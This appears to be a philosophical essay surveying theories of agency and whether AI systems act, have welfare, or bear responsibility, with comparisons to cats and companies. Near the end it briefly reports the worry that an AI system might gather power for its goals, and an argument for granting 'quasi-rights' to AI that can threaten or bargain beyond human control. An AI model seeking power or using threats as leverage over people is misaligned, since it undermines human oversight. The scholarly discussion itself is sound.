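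Suppose the owner now makes the agent pay for its own servers out of the shop's profits, so that it shuts down if the money runs out. Its existence then depends on what it does, much as a bacterium's does. But if agency required this, the agent would have begun to act on the day the owner changed the billing, and its earlier orders for stock would only have been things that happened in it. This is hard to believe, since it places orders the same way as before. Barandiaran and colleagues could say that paying for servers is not the same as making one's own parts, so the agent never acts at all. That avoids the odd result, but making one's own parts seems to have even less to do with ordering stock than paying the bills does.

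### Agency without reasons

If the vacuum cleaner or the software agent has primitive agency, it is a counterexample to the reasons premise, so the argument from reasons fails even if machines understand nothing. According to the DFG's description, Wong will apply the project's findings about primitive agency to artificial agents.

Even if a machine had primitive agency, that would not show that it acts for reasons. A vacuum cleaner that simply turns back when its charge falls to 15 per cent does not even represent what will happen if it carries on cleaning. To show that a machine acts for reasons, we would still need the kind of evidence that Butlin looks for in systems that plan.

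The best machine candidates for primitive agency also differ from the best candidates for acting on reasons. A language model answering one prompt has far more information than a robot vacuum cleaner, and it is much more plausible that it has beliefs, but it has no lasting needs to balance. The vacuum cleaner is the better candidate for primitive agency, although it has almost nothing that could count as a reason.

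## Whether agency is one thing, and what depends on it

Someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner acts and someone who says that nothing acts without understanding may just mean different things by "act". Similarly, a botanist who calls a tomato a fruit and a cook who calls it a vegetable don't disagree about tomatoes. One way to check is to drop the word and see what disagreement remains. A follower of Burge and a follower of Davidson can agree that a paramecium coordinates its whole body when it backs away from an obstacle, that this helps it survive, and that it has no beliefs or reasons. If they still argue about whether it "acts", that part of the dispute looks verbal.

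But Davidson and Burge also disagree about people, and would do so even if nobody ever called a paramecium an agent. Davidson used a woman's reasons to explain the difference between her raising her arm and its merely going up. Burge thinks she is active because of something she shares with much simpler creatures.

The conclusion of the argument from reasons is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that no machine does anything for reasons it understands, or that no machine does anything at all. Someone who accepts primitive agency can agree with the first claim and reject the second.

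### Kinds and degrees

At the symposium that Facal describes, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed that we stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished three forms of agency:

- *Minimal agency* is pursuing goals, interacting with an environment and adapting to it.
- *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions.
- *Rational agency* adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in the light of reasons.

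On this scheme, a paramecium could be a minimal agent, and a cat is probably an intentional one. Sebo also warned against holding machines to stricter standards than people, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, had already looked for an account of agency between two extremes. He thinks Davidson's account excludes every current machine, while the minimal account of Barandiaran and colleagues includes them all, so neither can distinguish a simple program from a sophisticated robot. (Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that their account includes them all, since they require a system to generate its own norms.) As a middle ground, Longin proposes a "minimal theory of mind", the ability to track others' goals and where they last encountered things, without representing their beliefs as such.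 A robot with this ability could predict that a woman will look for her keys in the drawer where she left them, even though someone has since moved them. The ability is a useful measure of social skill but an odd measure of agency, since an animal that lived alone and never kept track of anyone else could still hunt and build a nest.

Dung gives five dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- *Goal-directedness* ranges from reliably seeking some states and avoiding others to model-based control.
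- *Autonomy* is starting to act without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- *Intentionality*, in Dung's sense, is acting for reasons.

Like Chai and Railton's seven capacities, these give a system a profile instead of a single score. The scores below compare GPT-6 Astra, the model that worked out unfamiliar games in ARC Prize's tests, with a cat. They range from 0 for none to 2 for high and are only a rough illustration, since Dung does not use numbers.

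| Dimension | Astra | Cat | Grounds for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 2 | 2 | Astra predicts what its moves will do, and cats probably choose by outcomes, as rats can |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | Astra works out each game's goal itself, but only after someone starts it |
| Efficacy | 1 | 2 | Astra affects only a virtual world |
| Planning | 2 | 1 | Astra plans and revises long sequences of moves |
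| Acting for reasons | 1 | 0 | Astra revises its written plans, which may or may not amount to reflecting on reasons |
| Total, equal weights | 7 | 7 | |
| Total, autonomy and efficacy doubled | 9 | 11 | |
| Total, planning and reasons doubled | 10 | 8 | |

So either Astra or the cat can count as more of an agent, depending on how we weight the dimensions. If we instead treat acting for reasons as a requirement for agency, the cat is not an agent, and Astra's status depends on the most doubtful score in the table. Dung avoids weights by counting one system as more of an agent than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so he would not rank either Astra or the cat above the other.

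Efficacy is the least convincing of the five. If engineers connected Astra to an airline's booking system, its efficacy would rise even though the model itself hadn't changed. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have less agency because they lack efficacy, but it seems more natural to say that they have lost most of their opportunities to act. Shea suggests a different dimension, unity of purpose, which he thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked.

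Dung counts anything with minimal goal-directedness as an agent to some degree, so his account contradicts the reasons premise from the start. He also assumes that machines could be agents, because an account that excluded them all could not describe how they differ. This is a good reason to use his five dimensions, but it isn't evidence against the view that agency requires understanding. People who hold that view could use the same dimensions to compare machines and reserve the word "agent" for systems that score highly on the fifth.

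### A single essence

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, looks for a property that explains why the features of agents go together, as gold's atomic structure explains why it is yellow, dense and slow to corrode. He proposes the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one took different actions. He intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

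The ability to model outcomes could explain how a rat plans a route, stops pressing a lever when the food goes bad, and learns from a wrong prediction. The proposal also divides the cases differently from the other accounts. It seems to include Astra and exclude a paramecium, which represents nothing on Burge's view. It does not obviously require a grasp of why anything matters, since a system could predict outcomes without valuing them.

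But the case for an essence depends on the features of agency occurring together, and in machines they often don't. A language model answering one prompt may predict outcomes without having lasting needs, while a simple vacuum cleaner has needs to balance but predicts nothing. Davoody Beni can answer that only the model is an agent, or only the vacuum cleaners that predict, but then the essence explains fewer of the things that have led people to speak of agency, and he may have found only what planning agents have in common.

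### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual. They draw on anthropologists who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is being able to control and design one's behaviour and anticipate how others will react. Accountability is being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Accountability depends on other people, so on this view a system becomes an agent when people treat it as answerable. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that only one included any element of accountability.

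They ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, or give it a present and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, they think, AI agents have little agency so far. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies call their products agents to avoid blame for what the products do.

The way people talk gives some support for a link between agency and accountability. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, people were much more likely to say that a chairman had intentionally harmed the environment as a side effect of making money than that he had intentionally helped it. Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, explains this and other puzzles by suggesting that the concept of intentional action serves to focus our evaluations. But a concept can have a social purpose and still pick out something that doesn't depend on society. For example, we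 call some mushrooms poisonous to warn each other, but they would be poisonous whatever we called them.

The main problem with the social account is that people can be wrong about who is an agent. Slave-owning societies denied enslaved people most of the standing that Timaite and Castelle describe, but these people still planned, worked and escaped. A cat can also stalk a bird without anyone holding it accountable. Timaite and Castelle are more convincing about accountability itself, which a society can grant and withdraw. For instance, they point out that California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate.

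### From desires to welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if language agents have beliefs and desires, they may also have *welfare*, meaning that things can go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. Whether they have welfare depends on what makes a life go well. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well when it has pleasure and lacks pain, so a system that feels nothing probably has no welfare. According to *desire satisfaction* theories, a life goes well when an agent gets what it wants, so if the party planner in Smallville wants a party and people come, its life goes better. According to *objective list* theories, goods such as knowledge and achievement make a life go well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that Voyager, a program that steadily builds its skills in Minecraft, could have achievements.

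Many philosophers would reply that only conscious beings have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give us any experiences we liked while our real projects failed. Many people think life in the machine would be worse than real life, so more than experience seems to matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then ask why a being must feel anything to benefit, if satisfying a desire can benefit someone without changing how she feels.

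One answer is that consciousness may be a condition for having welfare without being a part of it. Similarly, a player has to be on the field for her goals to count, although being there scores nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, and then giving it a single unchanging experience of plain white. It's hard to believe that its satisfied desires would then start to matter. This is a good objection to the idea that any experience will do. But someone could still say that welfare requires the ability to *feel* something about what one wants, which the experience of white does not provide.

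Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think special restrictions on which desires matter for well-being are ad hoc, but some restriction seems necessary. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, and turning on radios doesn't seem to do him any good. Chris Heathwood therefore counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an act when it reasons its way to the act from its basic goals. But the same question then arises about the basic goals, because the radio man could also reason carefully about how to reach more radios. The party planner's basic goal is a sentence in a file, and we would need to know why acting on it involves genuine attraction if the radio man's compulsion does not.

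If attraction means seeing something good in what one wants, desire-based welfare depends on the kind of understanding at issue in the argument from reasons. If attraction is a feeling, this kind of welfare depends on consciousness. A newborn in pain has welfare but understands almost nothing, so welfare doesn't always require understanding.

Primitive agency is a much weaker basis for attributing welfare. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), minimal agency does not necessarily confer moral status. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues rely on consciousness and what they call *robust* agency, and see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have one or both in the near future. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that their arguments are inconclusive, but think that, given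 this uncertainty, we should treat such systems with extreme caution.

### What blame requires

People often treat free will as a precondition of moral responsibility. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List gives three conditions for it: being an intentional agent, having alternative possibilities and having causal control over one's actions. He argues that even Luther, who said "I can do no other", had an alternative, so his case doesn't show that someone can act freely without one. Luther could have renounced his views, but not without giving up his values. List also argues that when we explain a system's behaviour as a choice, we assume that it had options, as when we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop *rather than* stopping.

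A cat could meet all three conditions. It wants the bird, it could go round the pond either way, and its desire makes a difference to what it does. Yet nobody thinks the cat is to blame for killing the bird. So responsibility must require more than free will in this sense, and the obvious candidate is a grasp of moral reasons.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a view of this kind. She separates agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are also responsible for them. A small child who hits her brother may act wrongly without being responsible for it. Semler argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding, responsiveness to moral reasons, and the mental states that intentional action requires. But she denies that a moral agent has to be conscious. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she argues that a being could have the necessary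 capacities without consciousness, which would mean that a machine could be to blame for something without ever having felt anything.

This is plausible if blame is a judgement about how well someone responded to moral reasons, but less so if blame is meant to make her feel guilty. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) sets a more practical requirement, that threats and penalties can deter a moral agent. An official fears losing her job or her freedom and can't turn this fear off. Engineers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but can just as easily remove the response. This is a good reason not to rely on punishing machines, though a person who had lost all fear of punishment could still know that what she did was wrong.

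Understanding may also matter for being a person. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems without feelings could in principle be persons on John Rawls's political conception, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good. It is hard to see how a being could have either without grasping why some things matter.

### Companies as agents

A company is a useful test case because it has no single mind. It can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats it as the standard example of a collective, legal and non-human agent. But its legal status doesn't show that it acts in the same sense as its employees.

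List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some companies are agents. Social scientists cannot explain how firms and states behave without attributing goals and beliefs to them, and he thinks we should provisionally accept what our best explanations require. But some groups, such as the pedestrians on a street, are not agents, because treating them as agents explains nothing.

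List and Philip Pettit have described cases in which a group's view differs from its members' views. These cases are their answer to the objection that "the company wants" is only shorthand for what its managers want. Suppose three directors are considering buying a factory. Under the company's rules, they vote separately on three questions, and the company buys the factory if a majority says yes to each.

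| Director | Will it be profitable? | Is it safe? | Can we afford it? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The company buys the factory even though every director thinks it shouldn't. The company has a coherent case for buying, but no director accepts all of it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the comparison of companies to marionettes by pointing out that if Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer files the papers because of what she believes about Microsoft's action. The factory case makes this comparison look strained, because a puppeteer normally means her puppet to move as it does, but no director wanted the company to buy. Even so, Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether groups really exist, and contrasts List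 and Pettit's theory with an account of how individuals coordinate their intentions.

Even if companies are agents, their agency involves understanding, because Ana and the others understand why safety matters. A company is the reverse of the Chinese room, since the people inside clearly understand and the doubt is whether the whole does. So an agent may not need a single mind, but companies are not evidence that it can do without minds altogether.

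This also limits what we can learn from companies about responsibility. List thinks that AI systems, like companies, could under some conditions be responsible and hold limited rights. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies are the wrong model. One important difference is that a company can respond to moral reasons through members who understand them, whereas an AI system would have to do so itself. The example of companies also suggests that something can be responsible without having welfare, since many people blame an oil company for a spill without thinking that anything can be good or bad for the company in the way it can for a person.

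### Questions that do not depend on understanding

If booking software buys the wrong ticket, a court can make the owner or the manufacturer pay, as it can when brakes fail, without deciding whether the software acted. Calling the software an "agent" does not change this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that a legal agent extends the legal personality of the person she acts for, whereas in computer science an agent is a tool that extends what people can do.

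List would go further, allowing autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have made them moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because such AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. The objection seems right for many uses. A hospital can test how often a diagnostic program is wrong without finding out whether it understands what illness is.

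A machine can also be dangerous without understanding anything. Dung considers the worry that an AI system might gather power to pursue its goals, and thinks goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning are all relevant. He finds it unclear whether acting for reasons would make a system more or less dangerous. A system that could reflect on its goals might be harder to predict, but it might also give up a bad one.

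There may be a case for giving machines some protections regardless of whether they have understanding or welfare. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that if we keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain, and cannot credibly control them, it is rational to grant them "quasi-rights" to reduce the risk of conflict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that people who tie ethics to social cooperation should, as a rule of thumb, treat such systems as having welfare if political institutions could reduce their conflicts with us. But a reason to bargain with a machine is not evidence that it has welfare, since two hostile armies can agree to a truce without either caring how the other fares.
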